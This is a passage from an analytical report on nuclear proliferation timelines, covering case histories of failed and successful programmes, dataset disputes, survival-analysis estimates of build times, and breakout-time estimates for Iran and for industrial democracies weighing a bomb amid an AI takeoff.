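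| Iraq | 1982 | 9 years | The Gulf War and the inspections after it |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 years | An Israeli air strike |

These lengths show how long each state kept trying, but they are a poor guide to how close it came to a weapon. Libya tried the longest and never got near one.

South Korea's experience should worry an industrial country whose protector is also the AI leader. President Park Chung-hee turned to nuclear weapons because he doubted American protection after the United States began withdrawing troops from his country in the early 1970s. He arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials warned that this endangered the alliance and the loans South Korea needed for civil reactors. South Korea could not do without American protection, so it gave up the purchase by early 1976. Some weapons research continued for a while, which is why Hymans's count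 runs to 1978.

Libya gave up its programme in exchange for better relations and an end to sanctions. Muammar Gaddafi had tried to buy a finished bomb from China around 1970. When that failed, he spent decades looking for suppliers, and from 1997 he bought centrifuge equipment from Khan, who had by then turned his purchasing network into an export business. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Gaddafi publicly renounced the programme, with much of the equipment still in its crates.

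Brazil's armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme alongside the civil one, which had German help and international inspection. The generals handed power to civilians in 1985. In 1990 President Fernando Collor closed a shaft that the military had dug in the Amazon region, apparently for a nuclear test, and Brazil and Argentina soon agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Historians still disagree about whether any Brazilian leader had decided to build a weapon. If none did, the programme should be classed as an exploration.

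President Tito ordered the Yugoslav project in 1974 and died in 1980. The federation ran short of money and political unity through the 1980s, and the project faded out around 1987. It is the easiest of the six to overlook because no bombing or public bargain marked its end.

Iraq had plenty of money, but Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that it spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within a few months from reactor fuel that France and Russia had supplied years earlier. This crash programme made almost no progress. Outsiders who found the large secret plants in 1991 assumed at first that Saddam Hussein had been within months of a bomb.

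When American bombs began to fall in January 1991, Saddam's government kept its top nuclear workers inside their buildings as human shields. Hymans concludes that Saddam had basically given up on them by then. Hymans may be reading too much into this, since Saddam was careless with the lives of many people he needed. But the programme's dismal output supports the broader view that Iraq was not close to success when the war ended its work.

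Syria's programme is the most obscure. Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert in September 2007, and American intelligence officials later said it had housed a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. They were much less sure that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for separating plutonium. Hymans includes the case but acknowledges doubts about when the programme began, what it was for and whether the strike ended it.

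### Iran, the unfinished case

Hymans dates the Iranian project from 1985, which would make it more than forty years old. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003. If they were right, the dedicated programme lasted about eighteen years, and Iran then spent two decades increasing its ability to build a bomb without deciding to build one. The project's long history is therefore weak evidence about how long a determined state would need.

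In 2002 outsiders discovered a large, secret enrichment plant in Iran. A 2015 agreement limited the country's nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits. By June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agreement had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

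Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September 2025 and declared the agreement void in November, according to the agency's chronology, which the news site Tabnak published in Persian.

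A second war began on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit more nuclear sites before a ceasefire in April. In June, Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) described a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected his inspectors to return. But they have since visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

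In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. In a report dated 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. His inspectors could not determine the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of more than eight tonnes of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. These gaps in the agency's knowledge don't show that Iran is building a weapon. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that Washington doesn't know much more than the agency.

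Iran's deputy foreign minister said in mid-November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. On 29 November the head of its nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, added that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Some evidence suggests that Iran has not been hurrying to rebuild. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of it repairing the bombed plants, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, though his statement could not cover any plants that nobody outside Iran has found.

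### Secrecy, foreign suppliers and interference by leaders

A government that hides its programme cannot recruit openly or invite foreign specialists to help. It may have to buy through middlemen, who charge more and deliver late. Secrecy can still be worth these drawbacks. Iraq ran a large undeclared programme for years while international inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned of it only after the Gulf War of 1991. But discovery can quickly undo years of work. Syria appears to have worked for years on one hidden reactor, which Israel destroyed in a single raid after finding it.

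Because inspectors watch imported civil equipment, a military programme may have to duplicate what the civil one already has. Brazil's armed forces did roughly this, building their own enrichment technology while German-supplied plants operated under inspection a few hundred miles away.

Civil imports can still speed up a later weapons programme, because foreign firms that build a reactor usually train local staff to run it. Blanc thinks this training can shorten a weapons programme considerably. A country that already has nuclear power stations has most of this benefit before it decides to build a weapon, and new controls can't take it away.

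Dependence on a single supplier was a serious weakness. Both Pakistan and South Korea had counted on France for a plant to separate plutonium. The United States stopped both purchases by pressing France to withdraw from the Pakistani contract and South Korea to cancel its own. Pakistan carried on with Khan's centrifuges, but South Korea had no comparable alternative. Hymans writes that Iraq's programme became "abjectly dependent on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers".

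Comparing Khan's customers is the best available way to judge what a state can do with bought technology. Pakistan had Khan himself and produced highly enriched uranium within about ten years of his return. Iran bought designs and sample parts from his network in 1987 and announced its first successful enrichment only in 2006. Libya started buying in 1997 and had produced nothing of use when it gave up six years later. All three worked from related designs. The comparison is imperfect, because Iran may have been in less of a hurry and Libya had the least time. Still, the results differ too much for access to the designs to have been the main factor in how fast each state progressed. Each state also needed engineers who could make the machines work, which Khan couldn't supply.

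Hymans thinks political leaders were the main reason most of these programmes went slowly. Where one man rules and the civil service can't refuse him, he can override technical judgement. He promotes loyal people over competent ones and sets rival teams against each other, and the engineers lose interest. In Iraq the scientists began with enthusiasm, but a decade of what Hymans calls distrustful, divisive and domineering treatment wore it away.

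Hymans expects such leaders to interfere more the more they want the bomb. If an AI takeoff frightened one of them into demanding a weapon within two years, the demand might slow the work. Democracies with strong civil services should be less prone to this interference, but even they have no recent experience of running a weapons project in a panic. Hymans also based his theory on programmes that mostly had many years for problems to develop.

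### How much time sabotage and air strikes have cost

No foreign power interrupted the seven earlier programmes with an air strike or sabotage. Since then, foreign powers have attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Published estimates of the resulting delays vary widely, partly because they measure different things and partly because officials who ordered an attack have reasons to exaggerate its effect.

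Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started operating. Israeli leaders said it would have given Iraq a bomb within a few years, so in their view the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by at least that long. Hymans believes that the reactor was no real proliferation threat and that the raid persuaded Saddam to order a secret weapons project, which he had not done before. If he is right, the raid caused no delay and may have sped Iraq up. There is no measured figure for the delay, because any estimate depends on whether Iraq could have diverted plutonium from the reactor while French technicians and international inspectors were watching.

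Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years after the raid. Supporters of the raid can credit it for this, but the mismanagement Hymans describes explains the failure at least as well. The raid probably made Iraq try harder, but it also pushed the Iraqis towards methods of producing material that they had not mastered. We don't know whether they would have done better with an intact reactor and less motivation.

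The 2007 raid on Syria's reactor is the clearest success for bombing. American officials judged that the reactor was within months of being able to operate. Syria cleared the site and, as far as anyone has shown, never built another. Nobody can give the delay in years, because the programme seems not to have resumed before civil war broke out in 2011. Hymans, writing soon after the raid, warned against declaring the programme over, because Iraq had started again after its reactor was bombed in 1981. More than a decade later, his caution looks unnecessary in this case.

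Iran's enemies first tried less visible methods. Nate Barksdale, in a history of nuclear proliferation for History.com, lists cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of scientists. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at the Natanz plant destroy themselves, and Iran had to replace about a thousand. The Obama administration internally estimated the delay at eighteen months to two years, according to press reports in 2012. Sceptics noted that the plant kept producing enriched uranium and that its output recovered quickly. That output seems more consistent with a delay of months than with one of two years, though the worm may also have made Iranian engineers slower and more suspicious in ways that production figures do not show.

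The June 2025 strikes produced a much wider spread of estimates within days:

- Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that the programme had lost only a few months.
- Grossi thought that Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.
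- The Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years and then "probably closer to two years", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*.
- Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that rebuilding the three main sites would take "years".
- Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years", but Ynetnews' *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two* cites a CNN report that Israeli officials actually estimated two.

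Some of these are compatible, since a state might restart a small enrichment plant within months and still need years to restore three large ones. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, also points to what happened to Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. If Iran can still reach that uranium, it doesn't need to rebuild everything to make a weapon.

Later American intelligence estimates suggest that the strikes added roughly three to nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Before the strikes, the agencies thought that Iran could build one in three to six months if it chose to. Afterwards they said nine months to a year, according to a Reuters report carried by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. In May 2026, after two months of renewed war, the estimate had not changed. Experts attributed this to the surviving stockpile, much of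 it probably deep underground, according to Israel National News' *US report*.

All of these numbers describe how long Iran would need after deciding to build a weapon. By late November 2026, seventeen months had passed since the first strikes without any public sign of one. That is longer than the intelligence agencies thought Iran would need, but it doesn't show that they underestimated the damage, because Iran may not have decided to build a weapon. The second war also interrupted whatever Iran was doing. An attacker who can return whenever work resumes may delay a programme for years, even if each raid sets it back only months.

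The attacks may also have made Iran more likely to decide to build a bomb. Some analysts cited by the Council on Foreign Relations suggest that they could motivate Iran to seek one even if it was not doing so before. We can't yet tell whether they have. Iran's clearest public response has been to shut out the inspectors, which would give other governments less warning if it did decide to build a bomb.

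Iraq is the only one of the three with good evidence that an attack led to a larger weapons effort, and that effort still failed to produce a bomb in nine years. An attack can convince a government that it needs nuclear weapons, but the government must then replace the machines and train new engineers. Even if it is more determined, it may be further from a weapon than before the attack.

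## Cross-country data: average times, failure rates and what explains them

Political scientists have tried to estimate how long nuclear weapons projects usually take, and how often they fail, by listing every known project with its start and end years. The lists are short, and they differ most over the projects that failed.

### How the datasets date a programme

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a weapon into three stages: exploring, pursuing and acquiring. They analysed the stages with hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes the next step in a given year if it has not already done so. They mainly wanted to explain why states move towards the bomb, but build times can also be calculated from their data as the gap between the start of pursuit and acquisition.

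Jo and Gartzke record only whether a state has a weapons programme and whether it has weapons. When they can't date a programme's start another way, they use a noticeable rise in nuclear activity, such as buying a large reactor or building an enrichment plant. A small research reactor doesn't count. This rule can misclassify a civil programme as a weapons programme. They date Iran's weapons programme from 1974 and Iraq's from 1973, though the events they rely on don't show that anyone had decided to build a bomb. In 1974 the Shah's government founded an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States, and in 1973 Iraq opened talks to buy French reactors.

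The table compares their years with Hymans's for ten states where the two differ. Hymans's years come from his chart of seventeen projects, which he adapted from Singh and Way's data.

| State | Hymans | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | from 1945 | from 1943 |
| Britain | from 1946 | from 1941 |
| Israel | from 1958 | from 1955 |
| Taiwan | no project | 1967–1976 |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | no programme |
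| South Africa | from 1974 | from 1971 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974–1987 | 1948 or 1953 to 1963, and 1982–1987 |
| Argentina | no project | 1976–1990 |
| Iraq | 1982–1991 | 1973–2002 |
| Iran | from 1985 | 1974–1978, and from 1984 |

Iraq's attempt lasted nine years on one list and twenty-nine on the other. Libya's, the longest failed attempt on Hymans's list, is missing from Jo and Gartzke's.

Harvard's Belfer Center, which published Bleek's paper, summarises his count as thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. A second research centre's summary of his count gives sixteen launches, so even the number of projects is uncertain by one or two.

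Later researchers reuse these codings, so errors in them spread. In their 2014 introduction to a journal issue on proliferation, Gartzke and Kroenig describe the two older datasets as the standard measures. PNNL, a US government laboratory, tested its own forecasting model against Singh and Way's categories, which it treated as the "truth".

### The slowdown since 1970

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects have been slower and have failed more often, even though knowledge of nuclear technology has spread since the 1940s. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, three have succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average.

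The early projects in his chart took 3, 4, 6, 6, 9, 15 and 10 years, an average of 7.6 years. The three later successes took 18, 5 and 29 years, an average of 17.3.

Successful projects took longer after 1970 on any reasonable coding of the disputed dates, but the exact size of the difference is unreliable. For the seven early states, the shortest and longest build times in the case histories give averages of about four and a half and a little over eight years. The later average comes from three states, and falls to eleven and a half years without North Korea. Using Jo and Gartzke's start years, and their dates for the first weapon where no early test marks it, gives averages of about eight years before 1970 and sixteen after.

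The fall in the success rate depends much more on which list is used. All seven of Hymans's early projects are among his ten successes, and the chance of that would be only about 0.6 percent if the start date had no bearing on the outcome. But Jo and Gartzke also count five early programmes that failed. Counting each country once, from its first programme, their list has seven successes out of twelve before 1970 and three out of nine after. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

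Hymans has good reasons to leave out some of these five, since a research effort without a firm order from the country's leaders is not a dedicated project. But evidence of a firm order is easier to find when a project ends in a bomb, because historians then look for it, so the true success rate before 1970 was probably below 100 percent.

### Counting the projects that never produced a weapon

An average over successful projects measures how long a state takes if it succeeds, but a government can't know at the start whether it will. In Hymans's chart, the ten successes took 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 9, 10, 15, 18 and 29 years, with a mean of 10.5 and a median of 7.5. The other seven projects had run for 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 26 and 33 years without producing a weapon. Of all seventeen, three had succeeded within five years, seven within ten and nine within twenty.

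Leaving out the seven makes the typical time look too short, because a project that ran for twelve years without a bomb is evidence that a bomb can take more than twelve years. The Kaplan–Meier method uses this evidence. Medical researchers often use it for trials in which some patients leave before the end. Each project counts for as long as it ran. For every year in which a project succeeded, the method compares the number of successes with the number of projects still running:

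share still without a bomb = product of (1 − successes / projects still running), taken over every success year so far

A project that stopped in a given year counts as still running in that year. The calculation for the seventeen projects is as follows.

| Year of the project | Still running | Successes | Share that did not succeed that year | Estimated share still without a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
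| 3 | 17 | 1 | 16/17 | 94% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 88% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 82% |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 12/14 | 71% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 56% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 44% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 33% |
| 29 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 17% |

The United States succeeded in its third year, leaving sixteen of seventeen projects without a bomb. Fourteen projects reached a sixth year, when Britain and France both succeeded. Syria's project stopped in its sixth year and South Korea's in its eighth, so only ten reached the ninth, when China succeeded. Each later success lowers the estimated share without a bomb by more, because fewer projects remain. That share falls below half in year 15, so the estimated median is fifteen years, twice the median of the successes alone.

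The median depends heavily on Israel, which Hymans counts as taking fifteen years. The case history gave eleven or twelve, and using either number lowers the median for all seventeen to that number. Changing Iran's dates doesn't affect the median, which stays at fifteen whether its project is counted as lasting more than forty years or as ending after eighteen, when American intelligence thinks organised work stopped.

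A deeper problem is that the method assumes stopped projects had the same prospects as those that continued. That is reasonable for a patient who leaves a medical trial because she has moved house, but much less so for a weapons project that stopped because it was going badly, as Yugoslavia's did. South Korea's project fits the assumption better, since it ended because of American pressure rather than technical failure. But any state that depends on an ally for its security may face the same pressure, so a government starting a project would also want to know the risk of having to stop.

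The median time depends heavily on what is assumed about the seven unfinished projects. If none of them would ever have produced a weapon, it took eighteen years for more than half of all projects to succeed. If every one would have succeeded in the year its count ends, which is far too generous an assumption, the median would be nine years.

Chance also makes the Kaplan–Meier median uncertain, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about six to twenty-nine years. Even that interval is calculated as if the seventeen projects were independent draws from a larger population, but later governments learned from earlier ones and some projects helped others directly.

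The same method gives a median of 29 years for the ten later projects alone. Only two of them lasted that long, so the figure is too unreliable to use as a forecast. But it does suggest that Hymans's average of seventeen years, which excludes every later failure, understates how long a typical state in that group would have needed.

### Management and state institutions

Hymans rejected several simpler explanations for the slowdown before offering his own. He agreed that experience with nuclear technology should help, but the first three nuclear powers had almost none and finished quickly. The choice between enriched uranium and plutonium did not explain the pattern, since most states tried both. Wealth did not explain it either. Hymans reports in his later article that the states that built the bomb were on average considerably poorer per head when they started than the states that failed.

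Hymans's own explanation, as for China and Iraq, was management, which he thought depended on the quality of state institutions. He argues that a project runs well when its scientists have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the goal, often out of national pride. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, he distinguishes "legal-rational" states, where rules and professional norms restrain political leaders, from "neopatrimonial" ones, where a strongman can overrule anyone. Most early projects were in legal-rational states, and most later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

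Hymans also compared an index of government capacity with the efficiency of each project. His book gave the correlation as 0.77, but he later corrected it to −0.57. The negative sign apparently means that better-governed states took less time. A correlation of that size would account for about a third of the variation. Hymans calls the index very crude and relies mainly on his case studies.

McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, and Hymans replied. All the reviewers admired it, but two doubted that institutions explain as much as he claims. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union, a neopatrimonial state, had the second-fastest project in history. China, another neopatrimonial state, also succeeded. The United States, the fastest of all, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index.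 Fuhrmann also thought Hymans had dismissed political will too quickly, since it is hard to explain the speed of the American project without the Second World War.

Gaurav Kampani, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, disputed the theory's account of Iraq, which is central to it. Saddam Hussein largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani blamed the project's scientific chief, who preferred his own technique to a proven one and kept his teams from talking to each other. He also blamed Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry. He asked why the same regime succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons. In his view, Maoist China interfered with its scientists more than Iraq did but still built a bomb.

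Hymans answered that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people can overcome. He argued that China's leadership was divided, and that the project did best when a faction around President Liu Shaoqi, who favoured orderly administration, was dominant. As for political will, Mao's enthusiasm for the bomb both helped and disrupted the project.

These answers are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. If a good manager or a friendly faction can rescue a project in a badly governed state, almost any quick success in such a state is compatible with the theory. The theory also explains slow progress better than it explains why projects ended. Brazil's project ended under a new civilian government and Syria's ended after an air strike, and both might have ended that way even with excellent management.

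Kampani's objection about industry and skilled people is the most useful one for judging an industrial country, because it suggests a second advantage that such a country would have over Iraq or Libya. Michael Chase, another reviewer, similarly concluded from Hymans's own theory that American allies such as Japan or South Korea would be among the states most likely to succeed if they decided to build a bomb, and might do so relatively quickly. Hymans agreed. Neither gave a number of years, and one can't be estimated from the data, because no rich democracy on Hymans's list has started a project since the 1950s.

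### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states that still tried

The slowdown began at about the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, but Hymans gives the treaty only a small part of the credit. He argues that inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s, and that projects had already been going badly in the 1970s and 1980s. An essay republished by Bunk, a history website, likewise calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier".

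But treaty membership and failure do go together. Of the ten later projects, three were in states outside the treaty (Pakistan, South Africa and Brazil), and two of those succeeded. The other seven states belonged to it for at least part of their projects, and only North Korea got a bomb, which it tested after announcing its withdrawal. This pattern doesn't prove that the treaty stopped anyone, because governments confident of success may have been less willing to join. Still, the controls of the 1970s were stronger than Hymans suggests, as Pakistan and South Korea found when each failed to get its plutonium plant from France.

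The treaty may have had more effect on which states tried. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) cites a count in which 24 of the 58 states that could afford weapons activity engaged in it before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and 13 of 83 did afterwards, a fall from 41 to 16 percent. The count includes states that only explored the option.

If most well-run industrial countries stopped trying to build nuclear weapons, the average project would get slower even if no individual state found the work any harder, because the later projects would come mainly from poorly governed or badly isolated states. Some independent evidence supports such a shift. Earlier studies had found little difference between democracies and dictatorships in the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but Way and Weeks (2012) argued in *Making it Personal* that dictatorships built around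 one man are much more likely to pursue them. Hymans expects these same states to manage a project worst.

An industrial democracy should therefore not assume it would need seventeen years. It would probably run a project better than most states that have tried since 1970, but it would also have more to lose. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civil nuclear programme makes outsiders more likely to detect a parallel weapons programme and makes sanctions more damaging. Foreign suppliers can withhold fuel or parts, which would threaten the power supply of a country that gets much of its electricity from reactors.

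The "danger zone" article reaches a related conclusion from an index of nuclear development. States with little nuclear industry can't build a weapon, while those that have mastered the whole fuel cycle without building one have passed up many chances and are unlikely to start. The main risk comes from states in between. This finding concerns how often advanced states choose to build a bomb, and an unprecedented threat could change their choice. Because they have rarely chosen to build one, there is little data on how long it would take them.

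Seventeen cases are too few to separate these explanations. The early projects were mostly in industrial states with capable bureaucracies, at a time when no treaty forbade the work and great powers had little prospect of stopping one another. After 1970 all of these conditions changed at roughly the same time. Separating the effect of institutions from that of the treaty statistically would require several well-run projects inside the treaty and several badly run ones outside it, and there haven't been enough such projects.

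### Whether the state sprints, hides or finds a protector

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that a state's chance of success depends partly on how it pursues the bomb. He identifies four strategies. A sprinter builds as fast as it can because it doesn't expect anyone to stop it. A state in sheltered pursuit relies on a powerful patron that tolerates the work for reasons of its own. A hider tries to finish before anyone notices. A hedger develops the option to build a bomb without deciding to build one, so hedging is not a dedicated programme in the sense used here, though it may shorten a later one.

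When the projects on Hymans's chart are roughly sorted this way, the groups differ in speed and success. The first five nuclear powers sprinted, at least by the end, and took between three and nine years. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built their weapons while a great power shielded them from the worst consequences, and took 15, 18 and 29 years respectively. Among the states that hid their projects, South Africa succeeded in five years, but Iraq, Libya and Syria failed. India is hard to place because it stopped and restarted its project.

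The sheltered states may have been slow partly because a patron is more likely to overlook a programme that stays quiet, as Pakistan's did while American aid was arriving. But some of the pattern comes from the kind of state that can choose each strategy. A great power can sprint because others are afraid to attack it, and it also has more scientists and factories than a state like Libya.

A middle power would have trouble copying the fast group. It would have to sprint while inspectors watched, without a great power's ability to resist pressure. Many American allies that sought shelter instead would naturally look to the United States, but it is also the AI leader they might be arming against. Hiding would avoid that conflict only until the program was discovered, and states that have tried to hide their programs have a poor record.

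### Foreign help

Researchers disagree about whether help from abroad lets states build a bomb faster. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

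Other studies have reached similar conclusions. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) assembled data on sensitive transfers, the help most directly useful for a weapon, to explain why states provide it. In a separate study, he found that recipients of such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig cite a finding by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programmes make proliferation more likely.

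Alexander Montgomery disagreed with them, arguing in a chapter called "Stop Helping Me" that nuclear assistance can impede a weapons programme. Hymans, in his reply in McAllister and colleagues, wrote that Montgomery's statistical tests support his own view over Fuhrmann's. Hymans thinks well-managed projects benefit greatly from foreign help, while badly managed ones benefit far less and may suffer from it.

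Hymans's main example of harm is Yugoslavia, where international cooperation gave scientists the contacts they needed to leave for Western Europe. By the time Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, many of the people who might have built it had left. Fuhrmann accepted that this may have happened in Yugoslavia but struggled to think of another case. He suggested that Iraq, Libya and Syria would have done better with more training from abroad, and named India as a weakly governed state that clearly benefited. Hymans replied that India had unusually strong institutions for a developing country, so its success fitted his argument.

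The two sides could both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Fuhrmann's results cover the whole path from no programme to a finished bomb, so civil help could raise the chance of getting a bomb just by leading more governments to start a programme. Hymans and Montgomery ask whether help makes an existing project more efficient. Causation may also run the other way in Fuhrmann's data, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign civil agreements. His finding that the link is strongest for threatened countries is compatible with either direction.

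The best direct evidence on the length of a project is still thin. Blanc found that very few countries saved time by using foreign technology, but many of the countries studied were in no hurry, so the finding can't rule out that a determined state would save several years with the right supplier. Pakistan may have done so with stolen designs. But China and Israel also had substantial foreign help, and both took at least nine years to build a bomb by Hymans's count.

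## Estimates made in advance: engineers, a design experiment and intelligence services

No rich democracy has tried to build a bomb recently, so the government of such a country today would have to rely on advance estimates from engineers, officials and intelligence analysts. For Japan alone, these range from five years to "virtually overnight", the phrase Joe Biden used in 2016 when he was US vice-president.

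### Breakout time and latency

The shortest published figures are usually breakout times, which cover only the time needed to produce the fissile material for one weapon. Analysts calculate them by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the rate at which a state's known plants can do it. A state with more machines, or with uranium that is already partly enriched, has a shorter breakout time.

The 2015 agreement with Iran reduced the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The Obama administration said this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. In February 2023, after Iran had stopped keeping to the limits, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the breakout time had fallen to about twelve days.

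Kahl's twelve days was the time Iran would need to produce the fissile material for a bomb, not to build the bomb itself. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress the following month that Iran could produce the material in under two weeks but would need several more months to make a weapon.

In June 2025, Americans heard three very different estimates of how soon Iran could have a nuclear weapon. The White House press secretary said that Iran could finish one in a couple of weeks if its supreme leader gave the order. The intelligence agencies estimated three to six months. CNN reported that American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target. The last two estimates are compatible, because a weapon that can reach a target takes longer to build than a first device. The press secretary seems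 to have presented a breakout time as the time to a weapon.

A breakout estimate covers only the plants that outsiders know about. A hidden plant would make the true time shorter, while breakdowns or an air strike would make it longer. Inspectors have been shut out since the attacks, so nobody outside Iran can now calculate a reliable figure.

Diplomats use breakout time to judge how much warning they would get, and it works reasonably well for that. It is much less useful to a government planning a weapon, especially one that has not yet built the plants to produce fissile material.

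Estimates of nuclear latency are often wrong because they ignore the fissile material. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that by some estimates at least 40 countries knew how to produce nuclear weapons, but that they would also need the material. Greenpeace turned this into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb "in several months". Sagan gives this example in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* and finds a similar mistake in academic work. The political scientist Richard Stoll counted 48 countries with a latent capability in 1992, but he assumed that any country could buy uranium on the world market.

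Jo and Gartzke's index of nuclear latency rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. The index treated car and television factories as evidence of technical skill but did not require a country to have enriched uranium or plutonium. Sagan concluded that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera", because countries at the same technical level would take different lengths of time to build a bomb.

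### What engineers have estimated

In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated the time to a first bomb from three starting points. Nine countries, including Japan, West Germany and Sweden, had access to fissile material and could test a weapon within a year. Fifteen had a reactor but no separated material, and would need four years, the time required to build a plant for separating plutonium. All other countries would need at least six years.

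Only a few of these estimates can be checked against what happened. South Africa, in the one-year group, finished its first device two years later. Pakistan, in the four-year group, was already trying hard and still needed at least seven more years. Israel was also in the four-year group, although it had probably had nuclear weapons for about a decade. Most of the other countries never tried to build a weapon.

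The team called its numbers rough approximations based on American experience. Sagan points out that the team was therefore assuming every country would be as competent and as hurried as the United States, and would face no interference. He thinks the six-year estimate looks especially low, because it seems to assume that foreign suppliers would be willing to help.

In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues published a more detailed project schedule for a state that had uranium but had not enriched it. They estimated that a first weapon would take six and a half years at a normal pace and just under five in a crash programme, a saving of only about a year and a half. A state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would still need about four years.

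Sagan thinks this schedule could be too short or too long. It assumes American standards of organisation, which many countries could not match. But it includes time for careful testing and safety work that a government in a hurry might skip, and assumes the government had done none of the later work in secret beforehand.

A 2005 study at PNNL used the history of many countries, including those whose efforts failed. Countries had taken an average of three to eighteen years to enrich significant quantities of uranium, depending on the method, though each extreme came from a method that only one country had made work. Separating significant quantities of plutonium had taken ten years on average. According to the study, these times still applied, but Sagan doubted it because export controls had become stricter since many of the countries started, and the averages combined advanced industrial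 states with much poorer ones.

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear weapons programme, gave a more optimistic estimate in their 2009 book *The Nuclear Express*. They wrote that any well-industrialised country with enough talent, money and determination, such as Germany, Taiwan or Brazil, could have a bomb "less than three years from 'go'". They thought countries with suitable reactors or enrichment plants already running, such as Japan and South Korea, could do it faster.

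No country has been that fast. The fastest project in Hymans's chart, that of the United States during the Second World War, took three years, and the chart lists Brazil's project as having failed after twelve. Reed and Stillman also wrote that countries without a full industrial base, such as Pakistan and North Korea, might take "a little longer", but by Hymans's count Pakistan took 18 years and North Korea took 29.

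"Less than three years" could still be a fair guess at the best case for Germany or Japan. Both have far more industry than Pakistan had, and both already know that a bomb is possible. But the estimate assumes that the government has already decided to build one, that the project gets priority for the country's resources, and that no other state interferes. Each assumption that turned out to be false would add time.

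### The Nth Country Experiment

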